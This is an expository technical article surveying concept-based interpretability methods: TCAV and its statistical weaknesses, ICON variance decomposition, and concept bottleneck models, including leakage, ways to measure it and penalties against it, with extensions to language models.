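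The third test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. At level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. At level 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. The model also tended to grade level 1 eyes as level 2, and the doctor advising the group said she would want the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1.

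The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A positive derivative means moving towards "aneurysm" raises the level 1 score. This would explain the errors only if the same move raised the level 2 score more.

### What a significant score establishes

The t-test guards against vectors that are mostly noise, whose TCAV scores should vary between refits and average about 0.5. In the original experiments, "dotted" vectors sometimes scored highly for zebras at one layer, but the test rejected them.

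But even a small effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 is only 0.6 standard errors from 0.5 after ten refits, but 4.5 after 500. The researcher chooses the number of refits, and can therefore make nearly any consistent departure from 0.5 significant.

The average score also depends on how the researcher divides up the images. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) models the derivative for one input as a true value μ plus sampling noise with standard deviation σ/√N, where N is the number of images used to fit the vector. The probability that the derivative is positive is Φ(√N·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ/σ is 0.1, one vector fitted to 400 images gives a positive derivative with probability Φ(2), or 98%. Splitting the same images into 16 sets of 25 and fitting a vector to each set lowers the probability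 to Φ(0.5), or 69%, for each vector. If μ is zero, the probability is 50% for any number of images.

This explains a result that surprised Wenkmann and Garreau. In most of their experiments, the vector became more stable as they added comparison images, but the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling. They attribute this to inputs whose derivatives are close to zero, like image 4 in the table, and recommend averaging many runs with a modest number of images in each. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend fitting one vector to all the images and replacing each yes-or-no vote with the probability that the true derivative is positive. If image 4's derivative of 0.08 had a sampling error of 0.1, the image would count as Φ(0.8), or 0.79, instead of 1. Either approach makes the score more reproducible.

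Neither helps with a nuisance that is present in every refit. New comparison images change only one side of the contrast, so anything the concept images consistently share stays in the vector. The two-number network described earlier doesn't use concept b, but the derivative along b's mean-difference vector is positive for every input, so b gets a TCAV score of 1 in practically every refit.

"Red" also had a misleadingly high TCAV score for "striped triangle" in a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on data in which only triangles were red. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes a similar case in which the classes were horizontal and vertical lines and each orientation tended to have its own colour. The network learned the lines, but colour still got a high TCAV score.

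It is also useful to check whether a model's layers agree, and often they don't. Nicolson and colleagues compared the significant scores for each concept and class across layers. In 23% of cases on their synthetic images, and 14% on ordinary photographs, at least a quarter of the layers indicated the opposite effect from the rest. In a melanoma classifier, the concept "ruler" seemed to favour a malignant diagnosis at one layer and oppose it at another, although the concept vectors at the two layers were almost equally accurate.

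Agreement with expert expectations is not enough to validate concept scores. In the same classifier, the scores for medical concepts were mostly consistent across layers, and irregular features raised the malignant score, as a dermatologist would expect. But when the comparison images were lesions without the feature, the vector for *regular* blood-vessel structures was more similar to the vector for *irregular* structures than to any other vector. The vectors had apparently captured something other than regularity, and the group concluded that the scores could not be interpreted.

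### Small changes and large ones

The TCAV score counts only the sign of each derivative. In the table, image 4's derivative of 0.08 counts as much as image 1's 2.80. A concept with derivatives of 0.01 for four images and −2 for the fifth would also score 0.8, although its average effect would be negative. Kim and colleagues noted that a different measure could take size into account, and some later work averages the derivatives instead. The probabilities proposed in *α-TCAV* use size only in relation to sampling error. With enough images, the error for image 4 would shrink and its derivative would again count as almost 1.

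A derivative also describes only the effect of a very small change. For image 2, moving the activation a distance α along the first vector changes the zebra score by 1.2α − 0.64α². A step of 1 raises the score by 0.56, but a step of 3 lowers it by 2.16. Adding stripes to a plain horse is a large change, so the derivative at the starting point may not predict its effect.

The derivative can also miss a concept that the network depends on. Suppose the zebra score rises with the amount of stripes up to some level and then stays flat, and every zebra in the test set is past that level. All the derivatives are then zero, and since zero is not positive, the TCAV score is 0. That score would normally mean that stripes count against "zebra", even though removing the stripes would lower the zebra score.

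A significant TCAV score therefore supports only a limited form of sensitivity, one of the four claims set out at the start. It shows that at this layer, small moves along a vector fitted to these examples change the class score in the same direction for more than half of the inputs. (For scores below 0.5, the derivative is zero or negative for most inputs.) To test decodability, researchers must separately check the vector's accuracy on new images. The score does not establish that the network relies on the direction for unedited images, or that the direction is specific to the concept.

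One alternative is to change the concept in the image. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines a concept's effect as the average output when the concept is set to present, minus the average when it is set to absent. This measures the effect of large changes and doesn't require fitting a direction. If a network's output depends only on line orientation, recolouring the lines won't change it. The images are difficult to produce because the process must add or remove the concept without changing anything else.

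### Changing the score by changing the examples

The vector comes from a few dozen concept images, so someone who can edit those images can change the explanation without changing the network. Brown and Kvinge demonstrated this in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) by changing the pixel values of each concept image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They chose changes that moved the image's activation towards the average activation of unrelated images or of a different concept.

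After the first kind of attack, "scaly" appeared much less important for several classes of snake. After the second, in which Brown and Kvinge pushed photographs of corgis towards a honeycomb texture, "corgi" appeared important for recognising honeycombs. The strength of the attack varied by layer and class. The changes persisted when they refitted the vectors with 70 different comparison sets, so repeated refitting would not reveal the attack. Striped images altered using one network also made stripes appear unimportant for zebras in two networks with different designs.

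Schnoor and colleagues (2025) attacked the vector directly by searching for one that gave the derivatives of whole classes a sign chosen in advance. This is a worst case, and most audits have no attacker. But an accidental nuisance can affect the vector in the same way as the attack on the images, because whatever sets the concept images apart in the activations determines the vector, whether or not a person can see it.

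### Dividing credit among correlated concepts

TCAV tests concepts one at a time, so a concept can score highly because it accompanies another. The ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues used in the skin-cancer audit described earlier, divides a layer's variance among all the labelled concepts at once:

1. Label every concept in a set of audit images, and include the true class as a further variable.
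2. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activation values that vary together most strongly. Subtract both and look for the next such pair, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1%. This technique is called *partial least squares*.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Predict the activation sum from the top concept, then add the others one by one. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the concepts before it did not explain.
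4. Add up each concept's credit and divide by the layer's total variance. The remainder is the unexplained share.

In the two-number network, for example, the output is 3a, and b has a correlation of 0.9 with a. Analysed alone, b explains 0.9², or 81%, of the output's variance. If the auditor labels both a and b (leaving the true class aside), ICON ranks a first because it varies more closely with the output. ICON then credits a with all of the variance and b with none. If the auditor never thinks of a, ICON still credits b with 81%.

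The ranking matters most when two concepts are equally strong. In the layer that holds both a and b, their weights are equal, so their order is arbitrary. Whichever is ranked first receives about 90% of the variance, and the other receives about 5%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot determine which concept shared variance belongs to. They chose to assign it to the stronger concept because this reduces false alarms.

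The researchers first tested ICON on 90 networks trained on synthetic images. Of 100 candidate concepts, 85 had no effect on the images, so their true importance was zero. The researchers found the true importance of the other 15 by changing them in the process that generated the images. They measured error on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the last two hidden layers, ICON's average error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON. Part of the gap between ICON and probes or CAVs comes from scale, because probe and CAV scores are not shares of variance.

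When the researchers raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave the irrelevant concepts increased 8- to 12-fold. ICON's estimate of their importance rose by at most a fifth.

A method could avoid false alarms by missing real shortcuts, so the group also trained skin-cancer classifiers on images in which between 10% and 90% of the melanomas had the microscope artifact. ICON's share for the artifact at the output, relative to the other concepts and classes, rose from about 0 in the clean model to 43% in the most affected one. The accuracy gained from the artifact also rose, from 0.2 to 7 percentage points. The group then pasted in a timestamp that was absent from every model's training images and varied how often it appeared with the microscope artifact. ICON's share for the timestamp was below 1%, while the normalised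 TCAV importance varied between 0.5% and 11%.

The group tested ICON on two brain-scan cases without a known answer. In one, a network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, and drinking itself explained almost nothing more. When the group retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%. A smaller training sample could explain part of the drop, but a drop this large fits the view that the network had mostly learned to tell men from women.

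The other network predicted a person's age. A linear probe ranked employment status, sex and several other concepts highly, while ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the predictions to age and under 1% to the rest combined. The group then tested whether each of eight concepts was linked to the predictions after accounting for age and the other seven. Three were, and they were the ones ICON had ranked highest after age.

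These shares describe how predictions vary across unedited scans, so they are more direct evidence than a derivative of whether the model relies on a concept. They are still correlations, and Rane and colleagues recommend following them up with targeted tests. Age and the 30 labelled concepts left about 22% of the variance in the age predictions unexplained. Some of it may come from unlabelled concepts and some from labelled concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly, but ICON cannot yet separate the two.

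## Building concepts into a model, and how they leak

In a *concept bottleneck model*, or CBM, the designer reserves one number in one layer for each concept, so nobody has to search the model for it. The designer trains the number for "bone spur", for example, to match radiologists' labels. The model computes its answer from these numbers alone. Early versions were less accurate than ordinary networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) closed most of that gap by shrinking one layer of a standard network to one number per concept and penalising the network during training when those numbers were wrong.

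### Training the two parts

Write g for the part of the network that turns an input x into predicted concepts, and f for the part that turns concepts into an answer. The model's output is f(g(x)). Each training example consists of an input x, its true concepts c and the correct answer y. L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

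- *Independent* training chooses g to minimise the sum of L_C(g(x), c) over the examples, and separately chooses f to minimise the sum of L_Y(f(c), y). So f learns from true concepts, although it receives predicted ones in use.
- *Sequential* training chooses g in the same way, then chooses f to minimise the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y). Here f learns from the predicted concepts.
- *Joint* training chooses f and g together to minimise the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 the result is an ordinary network.

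Only joint training lets errors in the answer change how the network computes its concepts.

The group tested these methods on two tasks. In the first, the model grades the severity of arthritis in a knee x-ray from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use for grading, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the second, it identifies which of 200 species a photographed bird belongs to, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The attribute labels were noisy, so the group gave every bird in a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote within that species.

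| Training | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The x-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, which weight large mistakes more heavily than small ones. The bottleneck did not increase error on x-rays, but increased it by between 2 and 7 percentage points on birds. It also made the concepts easier to recover. On x-rays, the average concept error was about 0.53 in the bottleneck models, compared with 0.68 for linear probes on the ordinary network.

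### Correcting a concept by hand

A person can overwrite a CBM's predicted concepts while it is running. Suppose the model predicts a bone spur, but a radiologist sees that the bright patch is an imaging artifact. She corrects the bone spur value, and f computes a new grade from the corrected list. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels from their test data. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

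Correcting the bird attributes was harder because, in the sequential and joint models, f uses raw scores that can take any value, so there is no true score to copy in. The group instead used the 95th or 5th percentile of the scores in the training data. They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy improved here too, but not by much until they had corrected several groups of attributes.

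A bottleneck model seems guaranteed to reason with the named concepts, because the input can affect the answer only through the concept numbers. Those numbers also predict the concept labels accurately, and correcting them improves the answers. Training with concepts also seemed to make models less reliant on shortcuts. When the researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background and then shuffled the backgrounds for testing, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of birds and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. They attributed the difference to many species sharing a concept such as "black wing", which ties the concept less closely to any one background.

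The design does not guarantee specificity. Koh and colleagues used concept accuracy to judge whether the predicted concepts matched the real ones, and noted that a skewed test set could make this measure misleading. A score can contain other information even when accuracy is perfect, as the restaurant reviews showed earlier.

In one of their own experiments, on a joint x-ray model with λ at only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The predicted values must have contained something useful to f that the true values lacked.

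### One concept that does the work of ten

A concept's representation can contain information that the true concept label does not, which researchers call *leakage*. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed it by narrowing the bottleneck to a single concept. They trained x-ray models with one concept each and compared their predictions with those made from that concept's true value.

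| | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept did almost as well as a joint model with all ten. Predicting arthritis severity from the true value of one of the least informative concepts gave an error of 0.80, yet the joint model trained on that concept had the lowest error of all, 0.44. That model's single number must have contained a good deal of information about severity besides the concept it was named after. This was possible because the number can take any value, while the true concept has only a few levels.

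The sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the true values, but the group concluded that only independent training might give a CBM that works as intended. This was partly because Koh and colleagues had found that correcting concepts helps sequential models less. The sequential models also exceeded the true value for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09. Some of this may reflect imperfect labels. Most of the concept labels came from a single radiologist, and a network trained on thousands of such readings can be less noisy than any single reading. This could explain a gap of 0.05 but is unlikely to explain one of 0.36.

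Margeloiu and colleagues also asked which parts of a photograph affect each concept. Their saliency maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods they tried picked out the leg.

They cautioned that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, and such maps had already misled the online workers in the caption experiment described earlier. But the maps could be right. Every bird of a species has the same labels, so a network can predict "striped wing" by recognising the species from its head, shape or overall colouring. If so, the training labels would have favoured a network that used the whole bird, however the group trained f.

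### How an accurate score carries extra information

Suppose each input is a number x, spread evenly between −4 and 4. The concept is "x is above 0", and the task is to decide whether x is above 2. When the true concept label is "no", the answer is always no, but when it is "yes", the answer is yes only half the time. The best possible accuracy from the label alone is therefore 75%.

Now let g output the probability σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function from logistic regression. This score is above 0.5 exactly when x is above 0, so it predicts the concept with 100% accuracy. It is also above 0.88 exactly when x is above 2. If f outputs yes for scores above 0.88, it solves the task perfectly, and the model appears to the designer to need only one concept.

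Then someone replaces the scores with the true labels, 1 or 0. Every x between 0 and 2 now has a score of 1, so f outputs yes for all of them, and the accuracy drops to 75%. The predicted concept was never wrong, but the replacement removed the distance between x and the concept's boundary, which f was using.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this happens in practice, even without joint training. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the training and test images, so the true label for both concepts was always "no". With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a predictor given only these labels would be right 50% of the time.

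They trained g on the two concepts alone, froze it, and then trained f to predict odd or even from the two probabilities. The prediction was right 69% of the time.

A network that estimates the probability of "is a 4" gives every image a number that depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so even images whose correct label is "no" get different numbers. The group found that the scores correlate with position on the main axis along which the digit images vary, with absolute correlations of 0.72 for "is a 4" and 0.67 for "is a 5". Position on that axis alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

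Concepts that the group defined by dividing the space of images at random, without regard to meaning, also captured much of how the images vary, and they leaked more as their number grew. Leakage makes explanations from such a model hard to trust. An explanation that an image shows an even digit because of its score on "is a 4" would sound reasonable, although the data contains no 4s.

Leakage becomes more serious when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent variables. The task was to decide whether at least two were positive. They gave a jointly trained CBM only two concepts, "the first is positive" and "the second is positive".

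The highest AUROC these two labels allow is 0.875, which matches what a network trained on the true labels achieved. Both labels are positive in half of the cases where the answer is yes, and neither is positive in half of the cases where the answer is no. In all other cases, exactly one is positive. A random yes case therefore ranks above a random no case unless both have exactly one positive label. That happens a quarter of the time, and the ranking is then right half the time, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

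The CBM reached 0.999. Each of its two concept numbers also predicted whether the third variable was positive, with an AUROC of about 0.75, even though the variables were independent. A spare, unlabelled number, added to capture whatever was missing, did not reliably encode the third variable and sometimes encoded information about the two named concepts instead.

Leakage has remained a problem since these experiments in 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists it first among five main limitations of models trained on labelled concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in a widely used design whose final layer reads continuous concept scores, and none in the paper's own design. Rounding scores to yes or no limits how much information they can carry, but enough rounded concepts together can still carry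 more than expected.

### Concept layers in language models

The labelling and missing-concept problems are both harder with a language model. Nobody can label millions of texts by hand, and no list of concepts covers everything that goes into choosing the next word.

*Concept Layers* (2025) inserts a layer of named concepts into a language model that has already been trained. It finds each concept's direction by running the concept's name or definition through the model. A user can then, for example, reduce the influence of "politics" in a model that screens credit applications. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns concept dimensions without a fixed list of concepts and places them at several layers.

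In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) automated the concept labelling. For text classification, they asked ChatGPT to propose concepts for each class, between 208 and 476 per dataset, and used a sentence-comparison model to score how well each concept matched each text. They then set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed it for a class other than the text's true one. On Yelp reviews, this step raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

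The group introduced the step to correct wrong scores, but the step also leaks the class label into the concept labels. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, a positive review that complains about the price gets a target of zero for "overpriced". A model can then match the targets better by recognising whether the review is positive or negative overall, even though the group trained the concept layer before the final layer.

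In one test, deleting the "overpriced" concept from the Yelp model turned 2,726 negative predictions positive. A separate language model labeled 79% of those reviews as describing something as overpriced. It may have missed the concept in the rest, or the Yelp model's number for "overpriced" may also have tracked general dissatisfaction.

Lists written by language models can also include concepts that the input cannot show. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in lists for the bird photographs. A photograph contains no sound, so a number called "loud, rasping voice" can only track something else, such as the appearance of species with that voice.

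### When the answer can go around the concepts

To generate text, Sun and colleagues gave Llama3-8B a second layer alongside the concept layer, made up of numbers with no assigned meaning. The final layer uses both. This deals with the missing concepts, but the input can now affect the output without passing through a named concept. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that such a side channel makes it impossible to cleanly change one concept, because the side channel may also contain it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes these bypasses as a direct route for leakage.

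Sun and colleagues tried to keep the named concepts out of the side channel, an unlabelled layer. During training, they used a linear classifier to predict the concepts from that layer, and trained the layer to make the predictions uninformative. To test the result, they set one concept to a high value and the others to zero, generated text with the model, and used another classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen concept.

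| Dataset (number of concepts) | Concept detection, without / with this training | Text matches chosen concept, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 97% / 96% | 57% / 82% |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 98% / 99% | 69% / 95% |
| News topics (4) | 94% / 94% | 52% / 85% |
| Encyclopedia topics (14) | 99% / 99% | 21% / 76% |

The concept layer detected concepts almost equally well with and without the extra training, so its accuracy didn't show how much control it had over the text. Without the extra training, the concept numbers still had some influence, because results were above the 25% expected from guessing on the news topics and the 7% expected on the encyclopedia topics. The extra training gave them much more influence, but the method removes only what a linear classifier can find in the side channel.

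A model's output can also depend on its concept layer in ways that its concept classifiers don't measure. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, built models that write restaurant reviews from a *concept code*, which has 32 numbers for each of four attributes: sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. A classifier for each attribute predicts its value from the code. They requested a particular kind of review by adjusting the code until the classifiers predicted the desired attributes. The resulting text matched 41% to 47% of the requested attributes, compared with 42.5% expected by chance, and a language-model judge rated none of 20 samples as a fluent review.

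The adjusted codes were three to seven times further from the training codes than codes that worked. When Bing and Shao instead used a code typical of training reviews with the desired attributes, the same models produced 55% to 76% of the attributes correctly, even for a combination that had not appeared in training. So part of the failure came from moving the code outside its normal range. But the codes varied more between reviews with the same four attributes than between reviews with different ones. Much of the information the generator received under the names of four concepts was therefore specific to individual reviews.

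### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B from scratch with a library of concepts. The model splits the activation h before its final layer into three parts. The first is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second is a weighted sum of vectors for a much larger set of unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The third is the remainder, h minus the other two. Since the final layer is linear, the score of every possible next word is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts.

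However, the parts always add up to h, except when training randomly drops the remainder to discourage the model from depending on it. The layer therefore sorts the information into named, unnamed and unexplained portions, rather than restricting what passes through as ten numbers do in an x-ray model.

The group reports that named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of these contributions. The unnamed concepts are explicitly trained to reproduce whatever is left after subtracting the named ones, so the total could be high even if the named concepts contributed little. To check the names, a language-model judge rated how well the words that each concept's vector most favours fit its label, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

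Madsen and colleagues state that exact arithmetic does not rule out leakage. They give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The model's accounts would be correct about how much this concept contributed to a word and what happens if someone changes it, but the name would describe only part of what the concept encodes. To discourage this, they replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, always at first and less often later. While the labelled values are in place, the later computation cannot use any extra information in the predicted ones.

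Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing the named concepts could correct the model's mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B descriptions of 400 medical cases and checked whether it recognised the 144 that needed action. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts most associated with detecting that type of hazard and set them to various values. In the cases written by physicians, the best setting fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but turned 25 of 47 correct detections into misses. Editing random concepts fixed 26 missed hazards and lost 29 correct detections, and the difference was not statistically significant. The best setting for the hazard concepts was zero, which should have made the model miss more hazards if those concepts helped it detect them.

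Basu and colleagues suggest that the concepts contribute almost nothing, because 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01. But with 33,732 concepts, the remaining 0.08% is about 27 concepts at a time, a plausible number for a short text.

A bigger difficulty is that the model could barely do the task. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, from the model's developer, Guide Labs, describes it as a base model, meaning one without training to follow instructions. If the model had answered each physician-written hazard again at random, with the same 36% detection rate as before, it would have fixed about 30 misses and spoiled about 30 correct answers. The edits did no better than that, so they failed to correct the model. But because the model was nearly guessing, it made little use of hazard concepts that the test could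 have revealed.

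## Measuring, reducing and defending leakage

A score can predict its concept without error and still contain other information, so concept accuracy cannot measure leakage. Researchers quantify leakage with *mutual information*, which is defined using *entropy*. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has 0. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average drop in the entropy of B from learning A, and it is 0 when the two are unrelated.

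In the earlier example, the input x is uniformly distributed between −4 and 4, the concept is "x is above 0", and the task is to decide whether x is above 2. The answer is yes for a quarter of inputs, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The answer is always no when the true concept label is "no", and equally likely to be yes or no when the label is "yes", so knowing the label leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. The true label therefore has 0.31 bits of mutual information with the answer. The predicted score σ(x) fully determines the answer, so it has all 0.81 bits, and the extra 0.5 bits are leakage.

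### Two measures that can disagree

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define *task leakage* for one concept as this difference divided by the entropy of the answer:

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true concept, ĉ the predicted score and y the answer. The example gives 0.5/0.81, or 0.62. *Inter-concept leakage* is the corresponding excess between two concepts. If wing colour and beak shape are unrelated in a set of birds, but their scores rise and fall together, the scores contain information about each other that the true labels do not.

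In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measure how much information the predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer y beyond what the true concepts c give. This is the conditional mutual information I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | c, ĉ). To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts, then compare the classifiers' errors.

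The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose A and B are independent attributes, each present half the time, and the answer is yes if at least one is present. The table shows the leakage in bits, before any division, for a score named after A.

| Labelled concepts | What the score for A reveals | Parisini and colleagues | Makonnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | 0.5 | 0 |
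| A only | A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | B instead of A | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the true labels already determine the answer, so the conditional measure is 0 whatever the score contains. It detects only information from outside the whole list of concepts. The single-concept measure detects that the score for A contains information beyond A, which matters more when testing whether the model uses A. But it misses the leakage in the last row, because the score's loss of information about A offsets its gain about B. Poor concept accuracy would reveal that case.

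Parisini and colleagues tested their two leakage scores on pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. In one pair, which classified synthetic images of 3D shapes, both models predicted every concept and every answer correctly. They differed only in how heavily training had weighted the concepts. When the group replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's accuracy stayed the same and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. Both scores distinguished the two models. Across eight data settings, the correlation between task leakage and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Weighting the concepts more heavily reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons.

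These quantities are hard to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues generated data with 30 levels of leakage, and their estimates mostly fell when the true leakage fell. How reliably this happened depended on the type of classifier, and a few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. A small difference between two models' estimates is therefore weak evidence that one leaks more than the other.

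### Shuffled labels and rounded scores

Other tests check the model's answers for leakage. For example, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffles the concept labels so that they no longer describe the images. A model that answers only from the labelled concepts should then do little better than guess. If it remains accurate, its scores must contain something besides the concepts. This test produced the paper's finding, mentioned earlier, that continuous scores leak and its own yes-or-no concepts do not.

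The test shows how much a design can leak when its labels are useless, which is when leaking helps most. A model trained on good labels may leak less.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used a test that works on a finished model. They replaced each concept score with the model's yes-or-no answer, 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This doesn't change any concept prediction, but in the example with x, the same replacement lowered accuracy to 75%.

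Their models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types by a rule the group wrote. With three concept lists chosen or labelled by software, correcting the concepts made the models less accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and list. One model, whose concepts came from a language model, fell from 73% to 64%. Giving the models their own rounded answers lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so wrong corrections cannot explain the loss. Most of the loss probably occurred because any replacement destroys information in the scores, although a final layer trained on intermediate scores may also handle exact zeros and ones badly.

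### Penalising everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to a gap in the training objective. Each number z is trained to predict its concept c, which pushes z to be *sufficient* (to contain everything about c) but not *minimal* (to contain nothing else). A number that encoded the whole image would satisfy the concept loss perfectly.

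The excess is I(z; x | c), which is what z reveals about the image x to someone who already knows the concept. The group turned it into a penalty as follows:

1. I(z; x | c) is the average divergence between two distributions of z: p(z | x), for this particular image, and p(z | c), for all images with the same concept label. The divergence (Kullback–Leibler, or KL) is zero only if the two distributions are identical.
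2. Nobody knows p(z | c), so the designer puts a chosen distribution q(z | c) in its place. The average divergence from p(z | x) to q(z | c) equals I(z; x | c) plus the average divergence from p(z | c) to q(z | c). The added term cannot be negative, so the new quantity is an upper limit on the leakage, and training can push it down.
3. Let both distributions be bell curves with variance σ². The network computes the centre m(x) of the first, and the designer fixes the centre g(c) of the second. The divergence is then (m(x) − g(c))²/(2σ²).

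For a yes-or-no concept, the group set σ to 1 and g(c) to 3 or −3. The penalty therefore pulls the score towards 3 for every image that shows the concept, whatever else the image shows. In the example, x = 1 and x = 3 would both score about 3, and the final layer could no longer separate them. This depends on the random noise in z, because without it even scores of 3.00 and 3.01 would be enough to separate the two inputs.

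To test these *minimal* models, the group left some attributes off the concept list. They then measured what share of the uncertainty about those attributes the model's numbers removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. Each cell gives the result for the standard bottleneck model first, then the result for the minimal model with the strongest penalty.

| Images | Uncertainty removed about unlisted attributes | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy |
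|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (synthetic task) | 28.1% / 0.0% | 100% / 100% | 99.9% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (synthetic task) | 18.1% / 0.0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% / 17.6% | 84.8% / 84.8% | 73.8% / 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% / 2.4% | 96.3% / 95.8% | 77.6% / 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% / 0.7% | 98.1% / 97.6% | 91.1% / 88.7% |

On the two synthetic tasks, the penalty completely removed the unlisted attributes, and the model lost most of its accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because a model that uses only the listed concepts should often be wrong when those concepts cannot determine the answer.

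The standard models also kept information that was irrelevant to the answer. In Shapes3D, their numbers removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, and even the weakest penalty reduced this to zero. With that penalty, the numbers removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the unlisted attributes that did affect the answer, yet accuracy stayed at 100%. The numbers must still have contained the answer, so a small measured leak can support a large part of a model's performance.

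The penalty had little effect on CIFAR-10, possibly because step 3 uses a squared error, which is smallest when the score equals the average target. If a concept has probability p of being present in an image, that average is 3p − 3(1 − p), or 6p − 3. The best score therefore varies with p, and such graded scores leak information. In the synthetic images the concepts are unambiguous, so p is always close to 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10 the models predicted only 85% of concept labels correctly, which suggests that some concepts were uncertain.

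### Rounding the concepts

A *hard* bottleneck model passes only yes-or-no concepts to its final layer. Almudévar and colleagues tested two such designs, which had an answer accuracy of 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D, almost the same as with the strongest penalty. That is probably about the highest accuracy the listed concepts can support.

However, before rounding, the hard models' scores still contained about as much information on unlisted attributes as the standard model's scores. Rounding keeps this information from reaching the final layer, while the penalty removes it from the score. Rounding is therefore enough to support the claim that the answer depends only on the yes-or-no concepts, but not the claim that the underlying score measures only the concept.

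When the concept list is fairly complete, rounding the concept scores lowers accuracy only slightly. With all 112 bird attributes, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 67.5% accuracy with continuous scores and 67.3% with hard concepts. The paper's own hard model reached 72.4% by learning which concepts tend to occur together, such as a black crown and a black throat. Correcting one concept in this model also updates the others. Five corrections raised its accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for the standard hard model.

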